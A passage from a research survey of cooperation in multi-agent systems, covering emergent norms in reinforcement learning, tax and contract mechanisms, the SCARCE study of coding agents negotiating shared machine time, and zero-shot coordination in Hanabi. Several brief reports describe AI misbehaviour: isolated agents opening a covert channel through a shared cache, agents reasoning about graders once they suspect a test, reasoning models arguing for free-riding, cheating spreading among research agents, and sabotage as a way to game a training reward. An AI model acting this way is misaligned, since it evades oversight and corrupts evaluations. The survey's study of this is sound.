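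Nobody told the agents which colour to plant, so in a narrow sense they originated the norm. The process magnified early accidents. If agents happened to plant blue at first and punish those who planted nothing, the classifiers learned to label planting blue as approved, and the reward for conforming reinforced it. Some groups settled on blue this way, although no agent preferred it. However, the agents had only three colours to choose from, and the designers had built in the ability to hold a norm and, as with the envious agents in Harvest, a private reason to enforce it by punishing others.

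Vinitsky and colleagues also had to stop training the classifiers after 50 million steps. When training continued in the cleaning game, the group's reward rose early and then fell. They offer two possible explanations. Agents may have kept punishing cooperators by accident, which trained the classifiers to label cooperation as disapproved. Or, once a group had suppressed a violation, its classifiers may have received no more examples of it and lost the ability to recognise it, allowing the violation to return.

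Either explanation is a problem for an autocurriculum. Norms that dissolve after they succeed would keep returning a group to where it started. With frozen classifiers, the agents could still change how they behaved but not what they had learned to regard as wrong.

### Taxes, contracts and prices

A central authority can change everyone's incentives without relying on members to punish each other. In the AI Economist, a simulated planner learns to set taxes while the taxpayers learn to earn income. *Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Wang et al., 2022) describes that system and tests its own planner in the same simulated economy.

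Agents with different skills gather materials, trade them and build houses for coins. In the version that Yang and colleagues used, a game has ten tax periods. The planner sets a tax rate for each of seven income brackets at the start of each period, and the simulation shares the revenue equally among the agents at the end. Suppose four agents earn 10, 20, 30 and 100 coins and the rate is 50 percent in every bracket. They pay 80 coins in total, each gets 20 back, and they finish with 25, 30, 35 and 70. The planner tries to maximize total income multiplied by equality, so it scores poorly if its taxes make everyone equal but discourage work.

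As the tax planner and the agents learn, each changes the other's problem. New tax rates alter which work is worth doing, and once the agents have adjusted, different rates may be best. These changes made the original AI Economist hard to train. According to Yang and colleagues, it needed a hand-tuned curriculum and a gradual introduction of taxes, so its designers set part of the sequence of problems. Yang and colleagues' own planner calculates how a change in incentives will affect what the agents learn next, and it achieved a better balance of income and equality.

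The planner chooses the tax rates, but only within a format that the designers fixed. It cannot replace the tax with a building subsidy or a limit on gathering. The simulation collects all taxes automatically, so no taxpayer can hide income and no official can take a bribe. The designers also set the planner's objective, so the simulation leaves out the problem of overseeing the planner.

Formal contracts give the agents more say. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative Infrastructure*, a teaching unit, includes research that borrows this idea from economics to overcome conflicting incentives. For example, two players in a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 might sign a contract under which anyone who defects against a cooperator pays the cooperator 2. Cooperating then earns 3 rather than 2 against a cooperator, and 2 rather than 1 against a defector. Both players therefore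 cooperate and earn 3 each, instead of the 1 each they would earn by defecting without the contract.

The dilemma disappears because the software makes the payment. The Cooperative AI Foundation points out that central arrangements like this depend on whether anyone can implement them. If the members of a larger group had to collect such payments at their own expense, some could leave the collecting to others, a problem known as second-order free-riding.

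Agents can also produce an orderly pattern that needs no enforcement. In *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Johanson and colleagues (2022) trained agents to produce, exchange and consume goods. Prices came to vary with local supply, and some agents then learned to carry goods from where they were cheap to where they were expensive. This is a short autocurriculum, in which trade created price differences and those differences led to a new occupation. It doesn't lead to a dilemma over enforcement, because an agent that dislikes a price can refuse the exchange.

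### Coding agents that share one machine

Because people have written so much about rules, language models begin with far more knowledge of them than agents that start from random behaviour. *SCARCE* (Kumar, Abebe and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models make rules without being asked. It defines an emergent institution as a rule, norm or commitment that agents devise themselves and that lasts beyond the round in which it formed. One reason for the study was an incident at OpenAI in which about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents turned a shared software cache into a message board and invented conventions such as HOLD and VETO for managing shared files.

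In SCARCE, five coding agents work on separate tasks and take turns on one machine. Each task is to rebuild a program from its executable file and documentation. The agents can't read the program's code, so they have to run it to find out what it does, but they can run, compile or test something only during their own turn. In the standard setting, each agent works through up to four tasks in a row, with 25 minutes and 1,000 credits for each task.

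Agents get slots by negotiating in rounds:

1. Each agent states the place in the queue it wants, how long it needs and how many credits it will pay.
2. It gives its reasons.
3. It can exchange private messages with the others.
4. It votes on the order, and a scheduler sets the queue from the votes.

Agents have instructions to treat the bids as the main consideration. Bids are public, but remaining credits and time are private. Waiting in the queue uses up an agent's time, but negotiating doesn't. After each task, the agent writes a report on its progress and mistakes, and it can use this report in the next task.

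Kumar and colleagues analysed more than 1,500 trajectories, or records of agents at work, from eight models. Three language models labelled the negotiation rounds using a list of 21 behaviours. Four of the newer models regularly formed lasting arrangements. The table gives the percentage of rounds in the first task that showed each behaviour. A round can show more than one behaviour.

| Behaviour | Claude Opus 5 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 | GLM-5.2 |
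|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanging favours over time | 19 | 13 | 18 | 21 |
| Forming an alliance | 14 | 10 | 27 | 16 |
| Staying loyal to an alliance at a loss | 11 | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| Protecting a reputation | 30 | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| Using an alliance to shut others out | 2 | 3 | None | 6 |
| Making or citing a general rule | 19 | 7 | 5 | 5 |

The other four models, Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b, showed almost none of this. They relied on standard scheduling principles, such as letting the shortest job go first. Luna used a wider range of scheduling arguments when given more time to reason, but it still formed no alliances and exchanged no favours.

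Some of the rules settled ties. One agent proposed ranking equal bids by task number, because every agent could apply that rule without consulting the others. Another agent later cited it as the established tie-break.

Promises worked as precedents between particular agents. In one run, two GLM-5.3 agents each bid 350 credits for a 240-second slot. One argued for going first, then gave way because of a commitment from an earlier round. Keeping such a promise can be a sacrifice, since waiting 240 seconds would use up 16 percent of a 25-minute deadline. Agents also mentioned their reputations when deciding how to vote. One voted as it had promised while noting that the combined vote would probably leave it no worse off.

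### How long the arrangements lasted

Exchanges of favours, alliances and concern for reputation all fell to zero when GLM-5.3 agents kept no memory of earlier rounds. With memory, some arrangements survived from one task to the next, though no run had more than four tasks.

The agents' agreements usually weakened as a run went on, while bids rose. Between the first and last quarters of a run, the median winning bid increased from 350 to 625 credits for GLM-5.3 and from 300 to 875 for Kimi K3. Kumar and colleagues compare this to a bidding war that crowds out earlier agreements. They suspect that the reports between tasks contributed by encouraging agents to drop any strategy that had not completed the task. No model completed a program in its first task, so almost every strategy would have looked like a failure.

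General rules lasted longer in the version of the auction where agents could change their bids during a negotiation. In that version, the share of rounds in which they made or cited a rule rose from 33 percent in the first task to 73 percent in the third. When bids were fixed, it fell from 48 to 37 percent. Kumar and colleagues suggest that repeated bargaining took effort and gained little, so agents increasingly fell back on rules they already had. This shows that a rule can persist when it saves work, but it isn't evidence of escalation, because citing an old tie-break takes no new skill.

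Agents got better at judging their own prospects. In the first task, GLM-5.3 agents close to their deadlines bid 101 credits on average, while those with more time bid 46. By the third task, agents close to their deadlines bid 70 and those with more time bid 225, apparently because agents had learned to recognise when they could no longer finish in time. This improvement came more from experience with deadlines than from adapting to the other agents.

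The agents kept promises to their own disadvantage, but Kumar and colleagues don't describe any agent that accepted a loss to punish another for breaking a promise. They name the punishment of defectors as a question for further research. The alliances that shut others out imposed losses on outsiders, but those outsiders had broken no agreement. It is also unknown whether any of these arrangements helped the group, since the study didn't compare them with a central scheduler.

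### Whether language models have anything at stake

An agent that writes about honour and reputation may only be repeating what people write in such situations. Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026) generalise this objection in *Same Method, Different Task*. Language models learn mainly by predicting text, and the events they predict have no consequences for them. Cooperation is a problem only for parties who could gain by acting against the group, so a model might describe cooperation perfectly without ever having been in a position to gain by defecting.

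Downes and colleagues add that text seldom shows what would have happened if someone had chosen differently, so a model cannot reliably learn from it what reward each choice would have brought. They accept that language models can reproduce conventions and fashions, because these spread by imitation, but not that they can reproduce cooperation, punishment or the design of institutions.

Their pilot experiment placed 540 agents from three model families (Claude, Llama and Nova) in groups of four. In each of eight periods, every agent requested between 0 and 36 units from a shared store. In one condition, the instructions described payoffs that had no lasting effect. In another, each agent started with a reserve of 50 units, added the units it requested, and lost 20 units per period. An agent whose reserve ran out left the game for good. To survive all eight periods, an agent had to request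 an average of at least (8 × 20 − 50)/8 = 13.75 units per period. In a third condition, the instructions told the story without describing payoffs.

Afterwards, each surviving agent said how much it would take for each of ten amounts the others might take. None planned to take the maximum in every case, whereas about 30 percent of people in a related experiment were free-riders. Between 22 and 32 percent of the agents with reserves had gone bankrupt, depending on the model family. The Claude agents with reserves requested 13.4 units on average, just below what they needed, and 13 of the 60 went bankrupt.

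Downes and colleagues concede that the experiment contained no real dilemma. Agents could not harm one another and had nothing to free-ride on. The simulation granted every request in full, even when the store held too little to cover it, and the store's level did not affect any agent's payoff. An empty store always refilled to 30 units, so it could never collapse.

They still see the bankruptcies as a sign that agents followed the cooperative story instead of the payoffs. But the agents knew only what the instructions told them. An agent that believed in a shared store had a reason to take less from it, and going bankrupt could result from poor arithmetic as easily as from a lack of interests. The 47 bankrupt agents also never stated a plan, though they had mostly taken too little and were unlikely to be hidden free-riders.

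Other results from the pilot fit poorly with a fixed script. When others took little, Llama agents without reserves planned to take 30 units or more, while those with reserves planned to take about 18, just above what they needed. In the final period, when no later periods remained to protect, Claude agents raised their requests by 17.7 units without reserves but by only 6 with them. Downes and colleagues reply that a model can follow a described strategy until the description no longer supports it. That is possible, but it makes their account hard to test, because a self-interested agent would also take more at the end.

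The agents in SCARCE faced a more genuine conflict, because they shared one machine and each agent's slot delayed the others. The objection still partly applies, because the models' weights never changed, so an agent that lost a slot could learn from it only through its notes. A few GLM-5.3 agents with no time left wrote that the negotiation was probably a test and considered what the graders wanted. Many of the rules were also familiar. "Shortest job first" is a textbook principle, and ranking by number is an obvious way to break a tie. SCARCE is therefore good evidence that some models adopt and keep rules without being instructed to, but weaker evidence that they can invent an unfamiliar institution.

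Whether agents have interests of their own matters more for some questions than for others. Even if an agent keeps a promise only because people in stories do, its rivals have to take the promise into account, which changes the problem they face. Second-order free-riding, by contrast, occurs only if agents notice that they gain by leaving punishment to others and act on it.

Some language models do act on such gains. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) cites an experiment by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues on groups with costly punishment. Ordinary models contributed 69 to 94 percent, while models trained to reason before answering contributed 27 to 63 percent and argued explicitly for free-riding. This is consistent with the view of Downes and colleagues, who expect better reasoning to move agents towards whatever the stated payoffs reward,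 but it shows that models don't always follow cooperative scripts.

Downes and colleagues propose separating the explanations by limiting requests to what the store holds and letting the store collapse. Another group of agents would see the same reserves and arithmetic but stay in the game after going bankrupt. Giving agents varied personalities would show whether free-riders are missing because the agents' characters are too similar. The most direct test would compare models that only predict text with models whose training includes the consequences of their own choices.

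### Looking for a second-order dilemma

An experiment that supported the no-free-lunch argument would have to show four things:

1. The agents themselves establish the rule.
2. Enforcing it costs the enforcers something.
3. Some members leave that cost to others, and enforcement suffers.
4. The group finds a remedy that its designers didn't provide.

*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2021) meets the second and third conditions. Its learning agents can defect, contribute to a public good, or contribute and also give up some reward to punish defectors. Agents that only contribute always earn more than those that also punish, so punishment tends to decline. It helped to give agents that act alike in the game an added incentive to punish alike too, but the designers supplied this incentive themselves.

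Groups of language models tend to avoid costly enforcement from the start. *PAVE* (2026) describes an experiment by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues in which agents chose between a group that punished free-riders and one that didn't. Reasoning models consistently chose the group without punishment and exploited it, while GPT-4o agents joined the punishing group and cooperated. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) cites a human experiment in which people voluntarily moved to the punishing group.

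Letting agents punish each other can even reduce cooperation. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), agents contributed less to a common pot when a round of costly punishment was added. Calling the punishment a "fee" or a "deduction" made no difference, so the researchers attribute the drop to its cost rather than its name. The amount of punishment an agent received in one round also had almost no relation to how much it punished others in the next.

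*Internal vs. External* (2026) comes closer to the first condition, because its agents wrote their own rules. In a public goods game, one group agreed that every player had to contribute at least 1 percent of its wealth each round and that the system would enforce this by adjusting contributions automatically. No such system existed, so the agents read the rule and decided whether to comply. When an outside search program wrote the rules, it told agents to spend their own tokens on punishing others. The researchers conclude that a self-governing group is reluctant to impose such costs on its own members.

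The table sorts the main experiments by who made the rule and who paid to enforce it.

| Experiment | Who made the rule? | Who enforced it, and at what cost? | Was there a second-order dilemma? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Köster and colleagues | The designers | Agents, for a bounty | No |
| Vinitsky and colleagues | The agents, from a few options | Agents, with an added reward for conforming | The added reward was meant to prevent it |
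| AI Economist | A learning planner, in a fixed form | The simulation, at no cost to agents | No |
| Formal contracts | The agents, by agreement | The software, at no cost to agents | No |
| *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* | The designers | Agents, at their own expense | Yes, and the designers eased it |
| *Internal vs. External* | The agents, by discussion | Nobody, although the rules assumed an overseer | The agents avoided it |
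| SCARCE | The agents, during negotiation | Agents kept promises at a cost, with no reported punishment | None reported |

None of these experiments meets all four conditions. Work by Paglieri and colleagues (2026), cited by Kumar and colleagues, offers a possible lead. In a large group of research agents, cheating spread, but some agents began to audit the others and report offenders without being told to. This enforcement had no obvious designer, but it would count as a second-order dilemma only if auditing set back the auditors' own work and other agents left it to them for that reason.

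SCARCE could provide a direct test if its designers let agents spend credits to move a promise-breaker down the queue, and added nothing else. Everyone who relied on promises would benefit from the punishment, but only the punisher would pay for it. Researchers could then see whether agents punished promise-breakers, whether they began to leave the expense to others, and whether the group responded, for example by sharing the cost or refusing favours to those who never paid. Punishment theory suggests that this response would matter. In the model in *Sustainable institutionalized punishment requires elimination of second-order free-riders* (2012), a common fund for punishment survives only if those who don't pay into it are punished too.

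## Hanabi and the problem of unfamiliar partners

Second-order free-riding can arise only where interests conflict. In a common-payoff game, nobody gains by shirking, and the players' only difficulty is understanding one another. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed the cooperative card game Hanabi as a benchmark for this problem. By 2020, programs that had trained with copies of themselves scored about 24 points out of 25 with those copies, but some averaged less than 3 with a partner from a separate training run.

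### A game with too few hints

Two to five players build five stacks of cards, one for each colour, in order from 1 to 5. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and a single 5, which makes 50 cards. Players can see everyone's cards except their own. On each turn, a player does one of three things:

- Give a hint, by naming a colour or number and pointing out all of one partner's cards that match it. This uses up one of the team's eight information tokens.
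- Discard a card to recover a token, then draw a new card.
- Play a card. If it comes next in its colour, it joins the stack. If not, the team loses the card and one of its three lives.

The team earns one point for each card on the stacks. Under the published rules, a team that loses all three lives scores 0, but some researchers let it keep its points, so scores from different studies aren't always comparable.

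A team can give at most 29 hints: eight from the starting tokens, 17 from discards and four from completed stacks. Bard and colleagues note that this is too few to tell players both the colour and the number of all 25 cards they need to play. Good players therefore ask why a partner gave a particular hint. If someone points out a single red card when they could have given other useful hints, the card is probably playable.

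Experienced players go further with a move they call the finesse. Suppose that Ana, Ben and Cleo play in that order, the red stack is empty, and only the white stack is ready for a 2. Cleo holds the red 2, and Ana tells her that the card is a 2. Cleo will assume it is the white 2 and play it, which would lose the team a life. Ben foresees this mistake and reasons that Ana would give this hint only if he held the red 1, so he plays his newest card. This turns out to be the red 1, which lets Cleo play her red 2 on top of it, and one hint has led to two successful plays.

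The finesse relies on the simpler convention that a hinted card is playable. A convention is one of several equally good ways to coordinate, and it works only if the partners share it. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) gives another example of one convention building on another. Once a hint means "play this card", a player who doesn't play it can signal that something else is more urgent. Each convention partners share makes a more advanced one possible, so their play could grow more sophisticated without any rival.

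### How self-play reached 24 points

The 2019 study compared hand-written programs with programs that learned through self-play. The table gives average scores for teams of identical players.

| Program | Method | Two players | Five players |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmartBot | Hand-written rules that track what everyone knows | 22.99 | 20.25 |
| FireFlower | Hand-written conventions, with a search over its own move and the partner's reply | 22.56 | Not reported |
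| HatBot | Hand-written code for hints | Not reported | 22.56 |
| WTFWThat | A related code | 19.45 | 24.89 |
| Rainbow | Learning from 100 million turns | 20.64 | 15.26 |
| Actor-critic agent | Learning from 20 billion turns | 22.73 | 16.80 |
| Bayesian Action Decoder | Learning with explicit shared beliefs | 23.92 | Not reported |

HatBot shows how much a hint can convey once a team has agreed on a code. With five players, each partner holds four cards and can be advised to play or discard any of them, which makes eight possible recommendations. There are also eight kinds of hint, since the player can name a colour or a number for any of the four partners. HatBot numbers both the recommendations and the hints from 0 to 7, adds up the recommendations for all four partners, divides by 8 and gives the hint whose number matches the remainder. If the recommendations are 3, 1, 6 and 2, the total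 is 12 and the remainder is 4. The partner whose recommendation is 6 can see the other hands and work out 3, 1 and 2. These add up to 6, and only another 6 gives a total with a remainder of 4. The other partners can work out their own recommendations the same way, but a newcomer who didn't know the code would learn only the colour or number named in the hint.

No learning program in the study found a five-player strategy as good as WTFWThat's, which scored 24.89. The actor-critic agent stopped at 16.80, with much still to learn. Even with two players, about a third of 50 separate training runs seemed to level off below 15 points, in the kind of stable but poor equilibrium that the climbing game illustrates.

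The Bayesian Action Decoder did better by keeping track of what each action revealed. Suppose a card has a 30 percent chance of being playable, and the partner would hint at it 80 percent of the time if it were playable and 10 percent of the time if it were not. After the hint, the chance that it is playable is 0.24/(0.24 + 0.07), or 77 percent. The program updates a belief shared by all players in this way, using the acting player's current policy. Random exploration would normally make such inferences less reliable, because a partner can't tell a deliberate hint from an experiment. The decoder avoids this by experimenting with whole policies, each of which always gives the same hint in the same situation.

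The Simplified Action Decoder, or SAD, followed later in 2019. It gives the agents additional information during training and reached 23.97 points in two-player games.

### Scores with strangers

A high self-play score might reflect good play or a private code. To tell them apart, researchers train several pairs separately and then exchange partners. Let J(πᵢ, πⱼ) be the average score when an agent from training run i plays with an agent from run j. With n runs,

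self-play score = (1/n) × Σ J(πᵢ, πᵢ), summed over all runs, and

cross-play score = 1/(n(n − 1)) × Σ J(πᵢ, πⱼ), summed over all pairs in which i and j differ.

In the 2019 study, two-player teams of identical agents scored 20 or more. When Bard and colleagues swapped partners between teams, scores fell sharply, and some agents scored almost nothing with anyone else. The agents had learned incompatible codes. One used colour hints to tell its partner to discard the fourth card, while another used a different colour for each card it wanted its partner to play. Bard and colleagues also tried pairing learning agents with SmartBot, but it crashed because the agents made moves that its rules treated as impossible.

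Each agent had learned a good strategy, but the two strategies relied on incompatible conventions, so they did not work together.

### Ten levers

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) reduces the problem to a game with ten levers. Two players each choose a lever without communicating, and they score only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers look identical and are worth 1 point each, while the tenth is worth 0.9.

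Two agents that train together soon settle on one of the nine levers and score 1 every time. Agents that trained separately have no way to agree on which of the nine to use, so if each picks one at random, they match one time in nine and average about 0.11. If both choose the odd lever instead, they always score 0.9.

Mixing the two approaches doesn't help. If both strangers choose the odd lever with probability p and otherwise pick among the other nine at random, their average payoff is 0.9p² + (1 − p)²/9. This is 0.11 when p is 0, 0.25 when p is one half, and 0.9 when p is 1. Ordinary self-play would never teach an agent to choose the odd lever, because a pair that trains together can always earn more by agreeing on one of the other nine.

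The levers illustrate zero-shot coordination, or cooperating well with a partner never met in training. Hu and colleagues' solution, other-play, trains an agent with a copy of itself whose view of the game has different labels. Ordinary self-play maximises the expected return J(π¹, π²), where π¹ and π² are the two players' parts of the policy. Other-play maximises the average of J(π¹, φ(π²)), where φ is a random relabelling that leaves the rules of the game unchanged. In the lever game, φ shuffles the nine identical levers. An agent that favours one of them matches its relabelled partner only one time in nine, so it learns to choose the odd lever.

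In Hanabi, φ shuffles the colours, which can be arranged in 120 ways. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives a typical private convention, in which hinting "blue" tells the partner to play the leftmost card. With other-play, the partner might see the same cards as yellow, so the convention stops working.

Hu and colleagues added other-play to SAD and to a version of SAD that was also trained to predict whether each card was playable. They trained 12 agents of each type, using four network designs.

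| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with the extra task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The four methods differ by less than 0.2 points in self-play and by almost 20 in cross-play. A self-play score is therefore almost no help in predicting how well an agent will play with unfamiliar partners. *Generalized Beliefs for Cooperative AI* (2022) found a similar gap in a separate comparison, with cross-play scores of 6.26 without other-play and 16.88 with it.

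Other-play removes only conventions that depend on arbitrary labels. An agent can still use every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card", as one other-play agent did. Agents with the simplest networks cooperated almost perfectly with each other, while larger networks led to more varied strategies and lower cross-play scores. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) also describes a two-stage lever game in which other-play can have more than one best answer. Strangers who choose different answers fail to coordinate, so they need a shared rule for breaking ties.

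Hu and colleagues then recruited 20 members of a board game club, who each played one game with an other-play agent and one with a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. Teams lost all their lives in 45 percent of games with the other-play agent and 85 percent with the self-play agent, but kept the points they had scored. The self-play agent was not a good partner for people, even though it had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random starting point.

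### Ignoring the partner's reasons

Off-belief learning, which Hu and colleagues introduced a year later, removes the inferences that private codes depend on. The agent interprets every past action as if a random player had made it, but plans as if both players will act sensibly from now on. In the earlier example, a random partner would be equally likely to point out a card whether or not it was playable, so the hint would leave the 30 percent chance unchanged and the agent would learn only the colour.

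Hu and colleagues first tried this in a small game. Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can signal with a light bulb at no penalty, or give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob can see the pet. Self-play agents used the bulb, but half of them used "on" to mean a cat and the other half used it to mean a dog, so pairs from different runs sometimes scored 10 and sometimes −10. Off-belief agents always removed the barrier and scored 5. Removing the barrier, like choosing the odd lever, gives up part of the maximum score but makes the result independent of any private agreement.

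The method can be repeated. A level 2 agent interprets past actions as if a level 1 agent had made them, a level 3 agent as if a level 2 agent had, and so on. Each level adds one step of inference about a partner's reasons. In theory, every training run that starts from the same random player reaches the same policy at each level, so agents that have never played together should agree.

The table gives two-player scores. The last column gives each agent's score when paired with a program that Hu and colleagues trained to imitate people in recorded online games.

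| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play | With the imitation of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief, level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 16.54 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

Level 1 scored almost 21 points without any conventions, so most of a good Hanabi score comes from sharing facts and planning well. The next three levels together added about 3 points. At level 4, cross-play scores were nearly as high as self-play scores.

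However, scores with the agent that imitated people lagged by 7 points, and agents also struggled with other unfamiliar partners. Level 4 agents scored 21.78 with a partner that used colour hints to request plays, but only 14.46 with one that used number hints. Other-play agents scored 4.05 with the colour-hint partner and 22.81 with the number-hint partner. Cross-play between runs of one method is therefore an easier test than play with agents from another method. Hu and colleagues also point out that people, unlike off-belief agents, adjust to one another and introduce conventions during a game.

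### A generalist agent and human stand-ins

Changing how agents read the game also made self-play agents more compatible. In *A Generalist Hanabi Agent*, Sudhakar, Nekoei and colleagues (2025) trained an agent called R3D2 that receives the state of the game as text and chooses between actions such as "reveal blue 2". Earlier agents received a long string of ones and zeros whose layout changed with the number of players. R3D2 processes the text with a small language model and can handle any list of possible actions, so one network can play games with two to five players.

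R3D2 trains by ordinary self-play, yet in two-player games it scored about as well with agents from other training runs as with itself. Sudhakar and colleagues suggest that the agent treats situations that differ only in colour alike because their text descriptions are nearly identical, so it doesn't need the relabelling used in other-play. A version that read text but kept a fixed list of actions had lower cross-play scores, which suggests that the flexible actions matter too. The result challenges the idea that self-play must produce private codes, since the way an agent represents the game can determine which conventions are easy to learn.

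R3D2 also cooperated better with off-belief agents than the older self-play and other-play agents did. A version trained on all team sizes at once cooperated better with other kinds of agents than versions trained on only one. It had no more training overall, so Sudhakar and colleagues credit the greater variety of play in its training. However, they used only three training runs of each type, and cross-play scores were still lower than self-play scores in larger teams.

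*Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) provides stand-ins for human partners, built from a large collection of human games. Testing new agents with these stand-ins under a standard procedure is cheaper and more repeatable than recruiting people. The organisers conclude that agents need better ways to learn from limited human data, and they accept that only games with real people could fully validate the stand-ins.

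### Language models as Hanabi players

Language models learn from human writing, so they might begin with conventions that people share. Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, tested 17 models in teams of two to five copies, with ten games for each model at each team size. They used three setups:

- The basic prompt described the visible cards and what each player knew from direct hints.
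- A richer prompt also listed the colours and numbers that each card could still have, offered strategic advice and asked the model to estimate probabilities.
- In the memory setup, the model had to keep its own notes on what everyone knew and update them each turn.

The best models averaged about 15 to 18 points. Ramesh and colleagues put experienced human players at about 18 to 23 and the best programs that combine self-play with search above 23. Models trained to reason before answering generally scored above 13 even with the basic prompt, and the others scored below 10. The memory setup reduced the scores of the four leading models, by 1.2 points for OpenAI's o3 and by about 3.7 for o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Part of the difficulty was therefore keeping track of the game rather than understanding a partner.

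These scores go out of date quickly. GPT-4 rarely passed 3 or 4 points when Sudhakar and colleagues tried it, and the leading models in the 2026 study are from 2025. Scores also depend on prompts and procedures. Ramesh and colleagues measured 14.2 points for DeepSeek R1 in two-player games, where an earlier benchmark had reported 6.

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *VS-BENCH*, gave 15 models images as well as text and scaled the results so that random play scored 0 and a near-optimal player 100. The best scores were 56.7 in Hanabi and 17.1 in Overcooked, a video game in which players cook together. The models often failed to account for what their partners could not see. In Hanabi, for example, some predicted a partner's next move from cards hidden from that partner.

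All these scores come from models playing with copies of themselves or with conventional agents. Ramesh and colleagues ran a cross-play test in which one Grok 3 Mini agent joined a team of o4-mini agents. In the memory setup, teams of Grok 3 Mini alone averaged 14.9 points and teams of o4-mini alone averaged 11.3. The mixed teams scored between the two, whereas the score of two SAD agents from different runs would have collapsed. Shared human conventions may explain this, since both models learned from large amounts of human text. But the models' scores also had less room to fall than the SAD agents' scores, because neither model had developed a code good enough for 24 points. The result is only a promising hint, because the test covered just one pair of models.

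Ramesh and colleagues also fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters. They took about 6,000 decisions from games played by o3, had a language model rate the possible moves, and rewarded the smaller model for choosing highly rated ones. With the richer prompt, its Hanabi score rose by 7.5 points to about 12, roughly 3 points behind o4-mini. It also improved on some tasks unrelated to card games.

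| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing numbers as a group, in two sets of 200 games | 61.0% and 60.5% | 73.0% and 71.5% |
| Answering questions about events in very long texts | 37.2% | 43.6% |
| Following detailed instructions, best of ten attempts | 42.9% | 44.6% |
| Competition mathematics, best of ten attempts | 73.3% | 73.3% |

In the guessing game, ten agents each propose a number, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents hear only whether the total was too high or too low. The gain of about 11 points suggests that something the model learned from Hanabi helps in other cooperative tasks. The gain isn't evidence for an autocurriculum, because the small model learned from a fixed set of rated moves and no partner adapted to it. Researchers could test whether the gain depends on Hanabi being cooperative by training the same model on as many rated moves from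 a competitive game.

### Whether new partners keep getting harder

Each new partner with an unfamiliar convention gives an agent something to learn. An endless supply of such partners, each harder to understand than the last, would do for cooperation what an endless supply of rivals does for competition, but both the endless supply and the increasing difficulty are hard to achieve.

Variety among partners who learn together tends to disappear during training because they benefit from agreeing. A player can benefit from being unpredictable in a contest, but in a common-payoff game, a player with an unusual convention lowers everyone's score, including its own. While developing other-play, Hu and colleagues tried training a population of agents together, but this didn't produce high cross-play scores in Hanabi. In hindsight, they say, the lever game explains why. One population would settle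 on one of the nine levers and another population on a different one, so agents from different populations would still fail to coordinate.

Designers can keep the variety by training partners separately and freezing them. Sudhakar and colleagues cite two groups, led by Lupu and by Nekoei (both 2021), that trained agents with large pools of varied partners. Such a pool can teach an agent to adapt. Suppose the lever game lasts ten rounds, players see each other's choices, and each partner in the pool sticks to one lever. An agent that copies its partner's last choice then matches it in at least nine rounds. But copying works equally well with every partner in the pool, so later partners are no harder than the first.

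If two copying agents start on different levers, each switches to the other's lever, and they keep missing each other for as long as they both copy. They can solve this by each tossing a coin every round to decide whether to copy or stay. They match whenever exactly one of them switches, which happens half the time, so they need two further rounds on average. This is an autocurriculum, since this new problem arises only because both agents have learned to adapt. It ends once they match, because neither then has any reason to change.

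Designers might try to make training partners more varied by rewarding them for scoring badly with agents outside their own group. This could produce new conventions, but sabotage is an easier way to earn the reward. A Hanabi agent could open with an unusual hint, check whether its partner gives the expected reply, and deliberately lose all three lives if the reply is wrong. Its scores would look like those of an agent with a very different convention, but a learner would learn nothing about cooperating from it. Designers would need to check that each training partner can work with agents that understand its conventions, and that it still tries to win with agents that don't.

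Varying the game avoids this danger. A habit that depends on one kitchen in Overcooked, such as always passing onions across the same counter, stops working when the counter moves. Agents that train in many kitchens would have to rely on more general habits, which strangers are more likely to share. In Hanabi, R3D2's improvement after training with several team sizes modestly supports this idea. Other-play is less convenient here because, as *OvercookedV2* (2025) points out, it requires designers to list a game's symmetries in advance, and in Overcooked these change from one kitchen to the next.

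The table applies the four tests to three ways of training.

| Test | Self-play in Hanabi | Off-belief levels | A pool of frozen partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do other agents' adaptations create the challenge? | Yes, until the partners agree | Partly, but researchers decide when to freeze one level and start the next | No, the designers' choice of partners creates it |
| Does it need new skills? | Yes, when one convention builds on another | Yes, one more step of inference at each level | Yes at first, but later partners may need nothing new |
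| Do skills accumulate? | Yes, though many runs stop early | Yes, with gains of 2.5, 0.5 and 0.2 points | Yes, if training keeps returning to earlier partners |
| Do they work outside the training population? | Rarely, with R3D2 as an exception | Yes with other runs of the method, less well with imitations of people | Probably with partners who resemble the pool |

Self-play in Hanabi comes closest to escalation driven by the agents themselves, but the skills it builds are often useless with unfamiliar partners. Off-belief learning builds skills that do work with them, but researchers designed its sequence of levels. Unlike people, neither kind of agent learns an unfamiliar partner's conventions during play.

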